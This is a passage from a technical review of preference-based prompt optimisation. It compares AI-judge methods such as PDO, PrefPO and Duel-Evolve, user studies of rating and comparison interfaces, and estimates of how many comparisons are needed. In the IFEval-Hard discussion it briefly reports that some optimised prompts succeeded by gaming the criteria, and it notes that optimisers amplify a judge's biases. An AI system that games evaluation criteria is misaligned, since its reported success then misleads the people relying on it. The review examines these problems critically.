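| Geometric | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Tracking seven objects | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Web of Lies | 0.85 | 0.99 |

A judge that guessed would score 0.5, so Llama's verdicts on Geometric were barely informative. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, PDO overtook SPO on this task. Wu and colleagues suggest paying for a strong judge during the search, then running the finished prompt on a cheaper model. Newer models have since replaced both judges, so these results probably understate how well PDO would do today on questions with a correct answer.

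Both prompts often give the same answer, and the judge then has to compare their reasoning. These verdicts were less reliable, so Wu and colleagues tried giving them less weight, adding 0.7 to the winner's total and 0.3 to the loser's instead of 1 and 0. This often made progress steadier on tasks where the judge was weak at comparing reasoning.

PDO also did better than SPO on questions that people had typed into a search engine. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 against human-written ones. For questions that ask for a description, PDO's prompts averaged 4.68 and SPO's 4.50. The same judge had also guided the search for prompts, which could have favoured PDO. But PDO stayed ahead by 0.09 to 0.20 points when four other models scored the same answers. In a small check, people mostly agreed with the original scores about which answer was better.

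Double Thompson Sampling itself made a modest difference. After 15 rounds on the same description questions, the leading prompt averaged 4.61 when the algorithm chose the pairs and 4.48 when Wu and colleagues chose them at random.

### Rewriting the prompt that lost

PDO records who won but not why, so its rewrites don't address any particular fault. PrefPO, the method of Singhal and colleagues, has the judge explain its choice. If the user supplies only one starting prompt, a language model writes a variant so that there is something to compare it with. PrefPO then repeats these steps 15 times:

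1. It picks two prompts from the pool at random and runs both.
2. An AI judge compares the outputs against the user's written criteria, chooses one and writes feedback.
3. Another language model rewrites the losing prompt using the feedback.
4. The rewritten prompt joins the pool, and both originals stay.

The judge sees only the outputs, because a prompt written to get clear summaries may not produce them. PrefPO rewrites the losing prompt because the feedback is mostly about what was wrong with it. Keeping every prompt in the pool also prevents one wrong verdict from eliminating a good prompt, which can happen in SPO.

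Singhal and colleagues compared PrefPO with GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks. TextGrad repeatedly has a language model criticise the outputs and revise the prompt. GPT-4o answered the questions, and GPT-5 did PrefPO's judging and rewriting. The table gives average accuracy over all nine tasks and the results for four of them.

| Method | All nine tasks | Geometric shapes | Disambiguation | Film recommendations | Formal fallacies |
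|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 0.713 | 0.644 | 0.548 | 0.732 | 0.872 |
| GPT-4o, three worked examples | 0.829 | 0.676 | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.868 |
| TextGrad | 0.850 | 0.765 | 0.780 | 0.915 | 0.896 |
| GEPA | 0.870 | 0.903 | 0.698 | 0.948 | 0.912 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.873 | 0.899 | 0.776 | 0.956 | 0.862 |
| PrefPO with correct answers | 0.875 | 0.915 | 0.818 | 0.859 | 0.919 |
| PrefPO without correct answers | 0.839 | 0.807 | 0.677 | 0.774 | 0.929 |

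When its judge could see the correct answers, PrefPO beat the three other optimisers on four of the nine tasks and was about level with GEPA and MIPROv2 on average. This shows that comparisons with feedback can guide a search well, but a user with correct answers could have measured accuracy instead.

The version of PrefPO without correct answers is the better test of an AI judge. It beat the other optimisers on two tasks, but its average was only one point above that of a prompt with three worked examples. On Disambiguation, where the model must work out what a pronoun refers to, more training examples improved PrefPO only when they came with answers. Singhal and colleagues think that without answers, the judge couldn't reliably tell which outputs were better. Their description of the method also suggests that correct answers may still have helped choose the final prompt from the pool, even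 in the version without them.

PrefPO did about as well as TextGrad on IFEval-Hard, a set of 148 requests with strict rules, such as a minimum number of words. A request counted as solved only if all 20 responses to the final prompt followed every rule. PrefPO solved 82.4% and TextGrad 84.5%, each with a margin of error of about six points. Some of these prompts succeeded by gaming the criteria. Both methods chose the final prompt by its pass rate, which a program can measure for rules like these but not for style.

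Singhal and colleagues started with GPT-4o as both judge and rewriter. Switching the rewriter to GPT-5 improved results by 11.5%, compared with 6.1% for switching the judge. A good rewriter may therefore partly compensate for a mediocre judge, at least when the criteria are as clear as these.

### Reasons, and answers instead of prompts

Explaining each choice in writing takes a person effort, but an AI judge can give written reasons with every verdict. PrefPO uses each piece of feedback once, whereas *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) keeps all of it. A language model reads the current best version and all the feedback so far, then writes a new version. The judge compares the two and adds another reason to the feedback, whichever wins.

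Lee and colleagues tested how much the reasons help in designing molecules that might work as drugs. With verdicts alone, the average score was 8.17, barely above the 8.13 with no feedback. Adding reasons raised it to 9.91. However, these reasons included chemical measurements and comparisons with known drugs, which are much more specific than a comment that a summary sounds flat.

Feedback Descent also optimised prompts, beating GEPA on two of four benchmarks and losing on the other two. With GPT-4.1 mini, it scored 57.7 to GEPA's 51.7 on a fact-checking task, but 85.7 to GEPA's 94.5 on a privacy task. The verdicts in these experiments came from accuracy on labelled examples, so the results don't show how well an AI judge's opinion can guide the search.

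Drawings were closer to the summary problem. GPT-5-mini compared images in styles such as ink wash and stained glass, using a written description of each style. After five rounds, Feedback Descent's drawings won at least half of their comparisons in all 20 combinations of subject and style, even when the model that drew the competing images was given the same description. A description is evidently more useful when a judge also compares attempts against it.

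*DUEL-EVOLVE* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one model both to write candidate answers and to judge them. It improves the answer to each question rather than a single prompt for all questions. It gives each answer a latent score under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, so a win over one answer also changes the estimates for others. A form of Double Thompson Sampling then chooses which answers to compare and which to build on. A comparison counts only if the judge picks the same answer when their order is reversed.

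With a small Gemma 3 model, Duel-Evolve solved 94% of a set of maths problems, at least 20 percentage points more than any other method tested. With a larger Gemma 3 model, it solved 37% of a set of programming problems. Both models are now out of date, but the results show that a model can learn something useful from its own comparisons. However, Duel-Evolve has to repeat the search for every new question, whereas a good summary prompt can be reused for the next report.

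In *Tournament of Prompts* (2025), language models debate which of two prompts is better. The method ranks the prompts by Elo rating, as in chess, and combines the strengths of each pair into a new prompt.

### Describing the user's taste

All of these judges need instructions about what to prefer. SPO's judge receives a statement of the requirements, and PrefPO's receives the criteria. For search questions, PDO's judge compares answers on accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity. The user with the summaries could write "plain, but not flat", but the judge might interpret that differently from the user.

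A language model could try to write the description from a few of the user's own picks. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) give a model about 20 pairs of responses, with the preferred one in each pair marked, and ask for rules that would explain the choices. They group similar rules, check them on other pairs and turn the ones that work into a prompt. An AI judge preferred the resulting outputs to those of a model whose weights had been trained on around 1,000 pairs, with an average win rate of about 70% across seven datasets.

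The rules can also help a judge. Krishnan and colleagues had an AI judge count how many rules each response followed and pick the one that followed more. The judge picked the preferred response 80.6% of the time on average across five datasets, compared with 77.3% without the rules. Most of that gain came from the secure code dataset, where accuracy rose from 45.0% to 66.7%. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, the rules lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 69.0%.

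On a dataset of general helpfulness, the written prompt reached 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, while training the weights reached 0.70. Krishnan and colleagues explain that these preferences came from many kinds of request and didn't fit a short set of rules. One user's taste in summaries might fit better, because it concerns a single task. The user could compare 20 pairs, check whether the rules look right and let an AI judge make the remaining comparisons. Nobody in these studies tried this with a real user, and the rules may miss a quality like "not flat".

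### Optimising for the judge's taste

More comparisons average out random mistakes but not a consistent bias. Suppose the user's latent scores are 1.0 for prompt A and 0.5 for prompt B, so the user picks A's summary 62% of the time. After 51 comparisons, A has about a 96% chance of being ahead. Suppose an AI judge has the same taste, except that it likes longer summaries, which raises B's score to 1.5. The judge picks B 62% of the time, so after 750 comparisons B will almost certainly be ahead, even though the user prefers A.

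Wu and colleagues acknowledge that PDO optimises for the judge's standard of quality and may favour the judge's preferred styles. Karlekar and colleagues warn that Duel-Evolve will amplify its judge's biases, and think this may be worse for open-ended tasks, including summarisation. Nearly all the accuracy figures above come from tasks with correct answers, where a stronger model makes a better judge. A stronger model might also interpret a vague description better, but it still can't determine what this user meant.

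A judge that agrees with people at first may later stop agreeing with them. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call this judge drift. It can happen without any change to the judge if the cases it sees change. For example, a judge tuned on summaries of sales reports might do badly when the company starts summarising safety incidents.

Their remedy is to keep comparing the judge's scores with human ones and to optimise the judge's own prompt when necessary. Their experiments on customer service conversations scheduled up to six updates over 500 turns. Updating the prompt could restore agreement after drift, but no single optimiser or schedule worked best in every setting. The experiments also had a human score for every turn, which a company using an AI judge to save people's time is unlikely to have.

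## Ratings, comparisons and rankings tested with people in the loop

Someone who steers an optimiser with their own feedback has limited time and must choose a feedback format. How consistently people answer in each format isn't enough to decide between them. A better test is to give people different formats, let an optimiser act on their answers, and compare the results. Researchers have run several such tests, mostly with robots and images, and the largest also included summaries.

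### Six ways to ask

In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) had 360 people steer an optimiser. Half worked on summaries of news articles and half on the colours of photographs. Each person used one of six interfaces, so 30 people used each interface in each task. The paper dates from 2022 but only appeared in October 2026.

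| Interface | What the person sees | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Single rating | One output | Rates it on a slider |
| Comparison | Two outputs | Picks the better one or calls it a tie |
| Several ratings | A list of outputs | Rates each on its own slider |
| Strict ranking | A list of outputs | Puts them in order, without ties |
| Ranking with ties | A list of outputs | Puts them in order, with ties allowed |
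| Spaced ranking | A list of outputs | Sorts them into boxes running from "terrible" to "excellent" |

The spaced ranking combines an order with a rating. A user can put two summaries in the top box, leave the next two boxes empty and put a third summary below them to show that it is much worse. In the other two rankings, the software closes any gaps. All six interfaces have buttons for "I don't know" and "I'm satisfied".

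Each person worked through three articles or three photographs. The first four rounds showed outputs from settings spread across the whole range. From the fifth round, the optimiser chose the settings based on the person's answers, and the person could stop at any time. Each search lasted at most 20 rounds.

### Time per output and number of rounds

In both tasks, people spent less time on each output and stopped after fewer rounds when they compared outputs than when they rated them one at a time. For summaries, a round with two outputs took about as long as a round with one. This may be partly because the optimiser always included its current best guess in the pair, and the person had often seen something like it before. Ou and colleagues mention this repetition as a possible influence on decision times.

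Ranking a list took longer per round than comparing a pair, but no longer per output. In the summary task, people who ranked lists didn't finish in fewer rounds than people who compared pairs, so they spent more time overall.

Ou and colleagues still recommend the spaced ranking, mainly because they found that it led the optimiser to better results. People using it also reported more ties and said "I don't know" less often. In the photograph task, they felt they had given clearer feedback than people who compared pairs (82.8 against 68.9 out of 100). For summaries, the scores were nearly equal (75.2 against 76.1). Ou and colleagues recommend pairs when quick decisions matter most.

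### Problems with the reported results

Some of the paper's prose conflicts with its tables, and the conflicts affect the main recommendation. The first conflict concerns satisfaction, which combines four questions into a score from 0 to 100. The prose gives average scores for four interfaces in the summary task. These should match the averages calculated from the statistical model in the results table, which covers five interfaces.

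| Interface | Summaries, from the prose | Summaries, from the table | Photographs, from the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating | 57.0 | – | – |
| Comparison | 63.8 | 69.3 | 58.2 |
| Several ratings | 59.0 | 55.8 | 60.7 |
| Strict ranking | – | 57.6 | 61.6 |
| Ranking with ties | 73.7 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| Spaced ranking | – | 64.7 | 60.1 |

According to the results section, people who compared summaries were not significantly more satisfied than people who rated them one at a time. But the table gives a p-value below 0.001 for the same difference, meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if the formats were equally satisfying. The discussion section also describes the difference as significant.

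According to the results section, people were more satisfied with lists than with pairs. The table supports this for the ranking with ties on photographs. On summaries, however, satisfaction was significantly higher with comparison than with the ranking with ties. Comparison also scored 4.7 points higher there than the recommended spaced ranking, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

The second conflict concerns learned utility, the latent score that the optimiser infers from people's choices. Ou and colleagues write that the spaced ranking produced significantly higher learned utility than comparisons and the other rankings in both tasks. The table shows this for photographs, but for summaries, comparison appears to be 0.229 higher than the spaced ranking (standard error 0.028), and the other two rankings are about level with the spaced one.

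That isn't clear evidence that comparison works better. Latent scores have no fixed zero, so a higher average from one interface doesn't necessarily mean that its users got better summaries. The same objection applies to the photograph result, which Ou and colleagues use to support their recommendation.

More direct measures of the summaries barely changed. Ou and colleagues counted how many words and phrases each summary shared with a human-written reference summary, and none of the four versions of this measure changed significantly over the rounds. The summaries did get slightly shorter, which was one of the goals, and Ou and colleagues count a search as successful if at least one measure improves steadily. That criterion is easy to meet, because length was one of the settings the optimiser could adjust. But a person may reasonably prefer a summary that shares few words with the reference,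 so the flat scores don't prove that the search failed.

The interfaces also used different optimisers. Both rating interfaces used a standard method for numeric scores, the comparison interface used one designed for pairs, and the ranking interface used an extension of the pair method. Ou and colleagues tested all of them on artificial problems, and each did better than random search, but differences between the interfaces' results could still come partly from the optimisers.

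The optimiser for the spaced ranking apparently learned only from the order of the outputs and discarded ties, so the gaps and ties that people indicated had no effect on the search. A method that used this information might make the spaced ranking look better.

Finally, Ou and colleagues collected data from 635 people but kept only the 360 who passed their quality checks. One check removed anyone who spent less than about three seconds on a round of summaries. This check is probably easier to fail when picking a summary than when sorting a list, because picking is quicker.

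### Half an hour of ratings against half an hour of comparisons

People in that study could stop when they liked, so the amount of time they spent varied. White, Wu and colleagues (2023) kept it constant in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Twenty people each spent 30 minutes rating video clips of a simulated robot as good or bad, and another 30 minutes picking the better of two clips, in random order. A reward model learned from their answers, and the robot then learned to move in ways that the model scored highly.

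People gave about 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, so a comparison took about 60% longer than a rating. But each comparison covered two clips, so people got through 17.4 clips a minute when comparing and 14.0 when rating. This fits Ou and colleagues' finding that comparing is quicker per output. Rating is quicker per answer, and whether speed per output or per answer matters depends on how much the optimiser learns from each answer.

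In White and colleagues' study, robots trained from ratings did about as well as, or better than, robots trained from comparisons on two tasks with a known measure of success. The paper reports that ratings consistently did better both for the three best participants on each task and when one of the researchers gave the feedback. Those samples are small and selective, and even the full groups had only seven people per task.

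Participants also found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging than ratings, although they liked the two formats equally. This is evidence against Lin and colleagues' claim that people are more willing to compare than to rate. Comparisons were slowest on a running task where the two clips were often very similar.

The study may have understated how well ratings can work, because it allowed only two levels. In a separate test, one of the researchers tried scales with two to eight levels, and those with three to seven led to better robots than those with two or eight. More levels would probably slow people down, but one researcher's ratings aren't enough to tell by how much.

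### Comparing groups instead of pairs

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) also kept the time equal. Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning trained a one-legged robot to hop, spending 21 minutes on feedback with each of two tools. One tool showed pairs of clips. The other arranged all the clips in a ring, with similar ones together, and let the user select two groups and say which was closer to the goal.

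The software turned each group answer into several pairs. For example, comparing a group of four clips with a group of six gave six pairs. On average, people produced 86.7% more preferences this way, though these were not independent judgements. The error rate was 10.8%, compared with 12.8% for single pairs.

Group comparisons led to a better robot in seven of the ten sessions, with an average reward of 1,043 against 648. Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. If the two tools were equally good, one or the other would still win at least seven of ten sessions about a third of the time.

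In simulations, when the software chose the groups and both formats were limited to the same number of preferences, groups did significantly worse than pairs. The main benefit of groups therefore seems to be that people can give more preferences in the same time.

Letting the user choose the groups may also help. With the number of preferences still equal, a simulated user who chose the groups did somewhat better than one who compared pairs, but the difference wasn't significant. The user who chose the groups also knew each group's true average reward, which a real user would have to judge by eye.

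The experts found the group tool more efficient and more useful, but harder to use. The expert who used it to train the best robot overall called it "more cognitively demanding".

Comparing sets of outputs suits prompts in one respect, because a single summary can be good or bad by luck and a set of summaries would test each prompt more fairly. SPO's AI judge already compares sets of three outputs. But as with rankings, comparing sets is much easier with short clips than with long summaries.

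### Sliders, limits and mixtures

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) compared a slider that showed how strongly a person preferred one option in a pair to a simple choice that allowed "about equal". In two experiments with 18 and 14 people, a robot learned how each person liked a drink to be served, using ten answers in each format.

The robot predicted people's later answers significantly better when it had learned from the slider than from the simple choice, though this may be partly because those later answers also came from sliders. When people watched the robot serve the drink in the way it had learned, they didn't rate the result significantly higher after using the slider. They also found the simple choice slightly easier.

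In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) let people state more directly what they want. Twenty-one people chose AI-generated magazine covers that had to balance realism against vivid colour. They could set a target and a strict limit for each quality and adjust these after seeing some images. They also tried pairwise comparisons, full rankings and partial rankings.

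After two rounds, adjustable limits had led to better images than pairs or full rankings, though the difference was only borderline significant. People found the limits the most expressive format but also the most tiring, rating the mental effort at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for pairs and 2.25 for full rankings. Sorting a short list of images may therefore be easier than it sounds.

In a timed test in the same paper, one expert had 30 minutes to find a radiotherapy plan for each of three past patients. On a scale where 1 matches the plan the hospital had approved, adjustable limits averaged 1.11, full rankings 0.82 and pairs 0.80. The difference is large but comes from one person. Limits also need qualities that a computer can measure, such as radiation dose, so they can't be set on a quality like "not flat".

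Interface design can matter as well as the format. In *FARPLS* (2024), 42 people each compared 105 pairs of robot movements, using either a standard interface or one designed to help them notice details and settle on criteria. The second interface made answers more consistent without increasing mental effort, but people took longer.

A user can also switch formats during the search. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) propose starting with mostly thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and gradually moving to comparisons. Early comparisons often waste effort, because finding out which of two bad options is worse doesn't help find the best. Once ratings have identified the good options, comparisons are better at putting them in order. White and colleagues suggest the same sequence.

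Combining the formats also lets one answer affect the estimates for several options. Suppose a user prefers A to B and C to D, and then B to C. The third answer raises the estimates for A and B and lowers those for C and D. A later thumbs-down for B would also count against C and D, which rank below it. Such ratings would help show whether any prompt is good enough, which comparisons alone can't do. Goldberger and Rudi have tested their method only in simulations, where it beat the few existing alternatives.

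### From settings and robots to prompts

None of these head-to-head tests had people choose between prompts. In the summary task of Ou and colleagues, every summary came from the same small language model, and the optimiser adjusted four numbers, two for length and two for how freely the model chose its words. A small change to such a number usually has a small effect, so the optimiser can also learn about nearby settings from each answer. The effect of rewording a prompt is less predictable, so an optimiser may have to show people more prompts directly, which would favour formats that cover many of them quickly.

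Reading time could change the results too. White and colleagues used clips of one or two seconds, but reading two 300-word summaries takes over two minutes. If reading takes up most of the time, a comparison takes nearly twice as long as a rating, unless the user already knows one of the summaries. An optimiser could make sure of that by keeping the leading prompt's summary on screen and changing only the one it is compared with. But the user would then judge every prompt on the same report, and might end up with a prompt that works well only for that report.

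The user studies that involve prompts address different questions. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* compares answering a system's questions about an image with editing the prompt by hand. Lin and colleagues simulated the user in their image experiment, treating one prompt in the pool as the one the user wanted.

Wang and colleagues, who built Promptimizer, also gave it to ten YouTube creators for three weeks. The creators corrected their comment filters during their ordinary work, whenever they noticed mistakes, rather than sitting down for 30 minutes of comparisons. Six of them kept using the tool or wanted to.

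A fair test for prompts would give each feedback format the same pool, the same language model and the same amount of time. People would also need to judge the final prompts in more than one format, because Bansal and colleagues found that the evaluation format can change which method appears to win.

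## How many human comparisons are needed

A user tuning a prompt alone might tolerate 30 comparisons, perhaps 50. Lin and colleagues allowed APOHF up to 150 and report that it found good prompts with a small number. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on how many comparisons a prompt optimiser needs, but they had no human participants.

### Thirty tasks and four scenes

The main experiment used 30 short tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word or sorting a list alphabetically. Each task had 200 candidate instructions and a validation set of 20 questions with known answers, which APOHF did not have access to. Lin and colleagues used the validation set to simulate the user. They used each prompt's accuracy as its latent score and picked the winner of each comparison at random, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry–Luce model.

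The table shows the accuracy of the prompt that APOHF would have recommended at different points in six of the tasks.

| Task | At the start | Partway | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.45 | 0.45 (round 5) | 0.70 (round 10) |
| Second letter of a word | 0.00 | 0.00 (round 2) | 1.00 (round 4) |
| Informal to formal | 0.39 | 0.44 (round 5) | 0.47 (round 10) |
| Word sorting | 0.40 | 0.75 (round 30) | 0.85 (round 60) |
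| Larger animal | 0.30 | 0.55 (round 60) | 1.00 (round 120) |
| Sentiment | 0.00 | 0.00 (round 60) | 0.90 (round 120) |

The number of rounds needed varied widely. On the larger-animal task, APOHF first recommended choosing the second animal in each pair. After 60 rounds it recommended choosing whichever animal was not a fish, and it didn't settle on choosing the larger one until round 120. On the sentiment task, 60 comparisons produced no improvement, probably because many of the candidate prompts scored 0 and the simulated user answers at random when two prompts have the same score.

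Most of these gains came from throwing out instructions that misdescribed the task. A real user who wanted opposites could have typed "give the opposite of each word". The set-up also assumes that the user can supply 100 worked examples. Anyone with that many could keep 20 as a validation set and measure accuracy without making any comparisons.

The image experiment is closer to a matter of taste. Lin and colleagues wrote descriptions of four scenes: a garden, a street, a café and a room full of spotted objects. For each scene, they treated the image generated from one full description as the one the user had in mind. The simulated user preferred whichever image an image-comparison model rated as more similar to that target. Ten of the 200 candidate prompts were close rewordings of the full description. The other 190 used, on average, about 30% of its sentences, chosen at random, with some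 details changed. Having several very good prompts among many that left out most of the scene probably made the search easier than a real one.

APOHF beat three baselines on average across the 30 tasks and in all four scenes. The first baseline, random search, picks prompts without using the human's answers. The second, linear dueling bandits, replaces the neural network with a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. The third, Double Thompson Sampling, usually draws win rates for pairs, but here it draws plausible scores from a set of ten networks. Lin and colleagues ran each experiment at least twice, which is few repeats for the individual scenes.

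To test whether APOHF's choice of pairs matters, they also ran the variant that picks responses instead of prompts, keeping the network but choosing pairs at random. The results were significantly worse. So the experiments show that, with this kind of simulated user, a neural network and well-chosen pairs produce better results from 150 comparisons than these alternatives.

APOHF's experiments don't show that comparisons work better than ratings, because no baseline used ratings. INSTINCT, which shares several authors with APOHF, would have been an obvious baseline, with noise added to its numeric scores to imitate a person's ratings.

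### A user who is almost never wrong

The simulated user was also unusually reliable. Lin and colleagues rescaled the latent scores to a normal distribution, N(0, 100), so that the feedback would "not be too noisy". They don't report how often the user picked the worse prompt, but this can be estimated.

In the usual notation, 100 is the variance, so the scores have a standard deviation of 10. The gap between two randomly chosen prompts then has a standard deviation of 10√2, or about 14.1. The user picks the worse prompt with probability σ(−gap), which is 27% for a gap of 1 point, 5% for a gap of 3 and almost nothing for a gap of 10. Only about one random pair in six has a gap under 3 points. Averaged over all pairs, the error rate is approximately

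2 ln 2 / (√(2π) × 14.1) ≈ 0.039

or about 4%. If 100 was meant as the standard deviation, it is 0.4%. These figures are approximate because accuracy on 20 questions takes only 21 possible values, so the real scores can't be exactly normal. The error rate should also rise during a search, as the remaining prompts get closer in quality.

Real people make more mistakes than APOHF's simulated user, or at least disagree more. The experts in the study by Kompatscher and colleagues got 12.8% of their single comparisons of robot clips wrong. Two authors in the study by Puech and colleagues agreed on 69.6% of pairs of tutoring answers, while two copies of the simulated user would agree on about 94% of random pairs. If the two authors' disagreements were all noise, their error rate under the same model would be about 22%. Some of the disagreement was probably about what the described student would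 want, so 22% may be too high for a single person with consistent preferences.

Lin and colleagues tested noisier feedback, again with responses instead of prompts. APOHF's lead shrank as the noise grew, and with enough noise all the methods performed about equally. They didn't match any of the noise levels to human data, so it is uncertain how much of APOHF's advantage would remain with a real user.

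The simulated answers also came from the same logistic model that APOHF fits to them. Real preferences may not follow that model, and *Preference is More than Comparisons* gives some idea of how much this matters. In simulations with 2,000 queries about sushi and cars, Wang and colleagues found that methods with a latent score did worse than methods that kept a separate win rate for each pair. But on an artificial problem with far more options and only 200 queries, the latent-score methods did better than the standard pairwise ones. An imperfect model can therefore still be worth using when answers are scarce, as in the setting APOHF was designed for.

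With noise this low, ratings would also have worked well. The logistic model is equivalent to adding an error with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points to each prompt's score and picking the higher total. If the user instead rated one output from each of the 200 prompts, with errors of the same size, the highest-rated prompt would almost certainly be one of the best, because the prompts' scores vary by 10 points. The user would read 200 outputs, compared with 300 for 150 comparisons, and the method would need no neural network. Comparisons would have to be a good deal less noisy than ratings to do better here, and the simulation provides no evidence that they are.

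### What one answer costs

Each comparison means reading two outputs, so a full run of 150 would take more than five hours with 300-word summaries.

The simulated answers are also based on more evidence than a real user would have. Each answer depends on both prompts' accuracy over 20 questions, so a user would have to read 40 outputs to judge the prompts on the same basis, but in practice reads only one from each prompt.

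Suppose that on the antonyms task one prompt is right 70% of the time and another 45% of the time, and the user compares their answers to one question. If the two prompts succeed or fail independently, only the better prompt is right 38.5% of the time, and only the worse prompt is right 13.5% of the time. Otherwise the answers are both right or both wrong, and the user picks at random. The better prompt wins only 62.5% of the comparisons, even though the user never misjudges an answer. It would take about 41 comparisons, or 82 outputs, for the better prompt to have a 95% chance of having won more of them.

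The simulated user would hardly ever get this pair wrong. For example, if the accuracies of the 200 prompts had a standard deviation of 0.2, the rescaling would turn the gap of 0.25 into 12.5 points, and the user would pick the worse prompt about four times in a million.

Real outputs from two prompts usually aren't independent, because a hard question is hard for both. Showing both prompts' outputs for the same input reduces the effect of chance. The optimiser also doesn't need to work out which prompt is better in every pair, since it can combine results from similar prompts. But one reading is still much weaker evidence than an average over 20, so 150 simulated comparisons aren't equivalent to 150 human ones.

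### Pool size and shared structure

With 200 unrelated prompts, even a perfectly reliable user would have to make 199 comparisons to be sure of finding the best, because every other prompt has to lose at least once. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, work out how noise changes this. If each comparison is wrong with probability p, finding the best of n items with a chance δ of a wrong final choice takes on average about

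n × ln(1/δ) / [(1 − 2p) × ln((1 − p)/p)]

comparisons. The formula becomes exact as δ approaches 0, so it gives only a rough guide when δ is 5%. It also treats every pair as equally hard. The cost is proportional to the number of prompts, so doubling the pool doubles the number of comparisons. Measuring the win rate of every pair would be worse still, because, as Wu and colleagues note, the number of pairs grows with the square of the pool size.

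APOHF can require fewer than 199 comparisons because it assumes that prompts with similar embeddings have similar scores. In the best case, the prompts would be so closely related that each answer ruled out half of those remaining. Eight reliable answers would be enough for 200 prompts, and doubling the pool would add only one more. Noise reduces the information in each answer, so more would be needed. The table gives estimates for both extremes, with δ at 5% for the unrelated prompts.

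| Share of wrong answers | 200 unrelated prompts | 200 prompts with ideal shared structure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 199 | 8 |
| 4% | about 205 | about 10 |
| 13% | about 420 | about 17 |
| 22% | about 845 | about 32 |

The right-hand column is a minimum that no real method is likely to reach, since few comparisons split the candidates so neatly. Real prompts fall somewhere between the columns, and their position probably matters more than the user's error rate. The number of comparisons needed differs by a factor of more than 20 between the columns, but only by a factor of three or four between error rates of 4% and 22%.

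Dueling bandit theory supports the idea that structure matters more than pool size. Regret bounds for linear scores depend on the number of features but not the number of options. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) extends this to much more general score functions. The main term in its bound depends on how complicated the score function could be, so adding options doesn't make the problem harder if a simple function still describes them all. Its algorithm chooses both options in a comparison together, looking for a pair with high predicted scores and an uncertain difference.

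They also conclude that learning from comparisons is as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards, but this concerns how regret grows over a long run. The regret bound has a second term containing a constant κ, which gets larger as the scores spread out. If latent scores range from −5 to 5, κ is already more than 22,000. This second term grows more slowly than the main one, but it could easily be much larger in the first 50 answers. The result also doesn't establish that people's comparisons are less noisy than their ratings.

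APOHF collects at most 150 comparisons, far fewer than the theory calls for. Its text embeddings have 768 numbers, so it can't learn separately what each one contributes. It can succeed only if a few broad differences between prompts explain most of the user's preferences. That seems plausible when many of the 200 candidate prompts misdescribe the task, but less so when all 200 are rewordings of "summarise this report in a plain but not flat style".

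### Very small budgets

Bhandari (2026) tests PARWiS, an algorithm for finding the best of 20 items in 40, 60 or 80 comparisons without using information about how similar the items are. Its first 19 comparisons build a rough ranking, and it then repeatedly compares the pair whose result could change that ranking most.

On a set of jokes, PARWiS found the best one in 47% of 30 simulated runs. This was a fairly easy case, because the best joke would beat the second best about 81% of the time. With 40 comparisons, Double Thompson Sampling succeeded in 17% of runs and random pairs in 3%. On a set of popular films, where the top two were almost tied, PARWiS succeeded in only 17% of runs. Missing the best item isn't always a serious failure, though, since the joke PARWiS recommended had an average true rank of about 2.

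PARWiS had exactly the same success rate with 40, 60 and 80 comparisons. The extra comparisons should have helped at least a little, so there may be a problem in the implementation. Double Thompson Sampling improved on the jokes, reaching 47% with 80 comparisons.

Another way to save comparisons is to trust every answer completely. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) does this to choose from a pool of 20 texts or 40 images. Its method, UserAlign, represents a user's taste as a set of weights on the features of each output. After each answer, it discards every set of weights that would have led to the opposite choice. It stops when no remaining set of weights makes another output look much better than the current favourite.

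A more cautious version of UserAlign allows for noise and comes with a guarantee, but the guaranteed number of comparisons grows slightly faster than the square of the pool size. The quick version lacks that protection. The chance that ten answers are all correct is 66% if 4% of answers are wrong, and 8% if 22% are wrong. A wrong answer about two nearly equal outputs may do little harm, because weights close to the true ones can still be consistent with it, but a wrong answer about two very different outputs could rule out everything the user likes.

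Puech and colleagues instead limit the choice to six prompts, with 24 comparisons per student. Their simulation is more demanding than APOHF's in one respect. A language model playing the student judged each pair 16 times, in both orders, and the simulated choices follow those results instead of a formula that the algorithm assumes. Even with perfect information about a student's taste, an algorithm would have some regret here, because it has to show a second-best answer next to the best one. Puech and colleagues subtract this unavoidable regret when they measure performance, which makes it easier to see how much the 24 comparisons helped.

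The best evidence from real people comes from images. Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, asked people to steer an image model towards a target image over 50 rounds. Their method, MultiBO, shows four images at a time and lets the person pick the closest. It extends the Bradley–Terry–Luce model to several options, so the chance of picking image w is

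e^(f(w)) / (the sum of e^(f(j)) over all the images shown)

where f is the latent score. With two images, this is the same as the original formula.

After 50 rounds, picking from four images gave a similarity to the target of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for picking from two. Part of the improvement may just come from seeing more images, since people shown four per round saw 200 in total and people shown two saw 100. Ten images per round did worse than four or six on a second measure, where lower is better. Four scored 0.55, six 0.54 and ten 0.64. Rajagopalan and colleagues think people choose less reliably when there are too many options.

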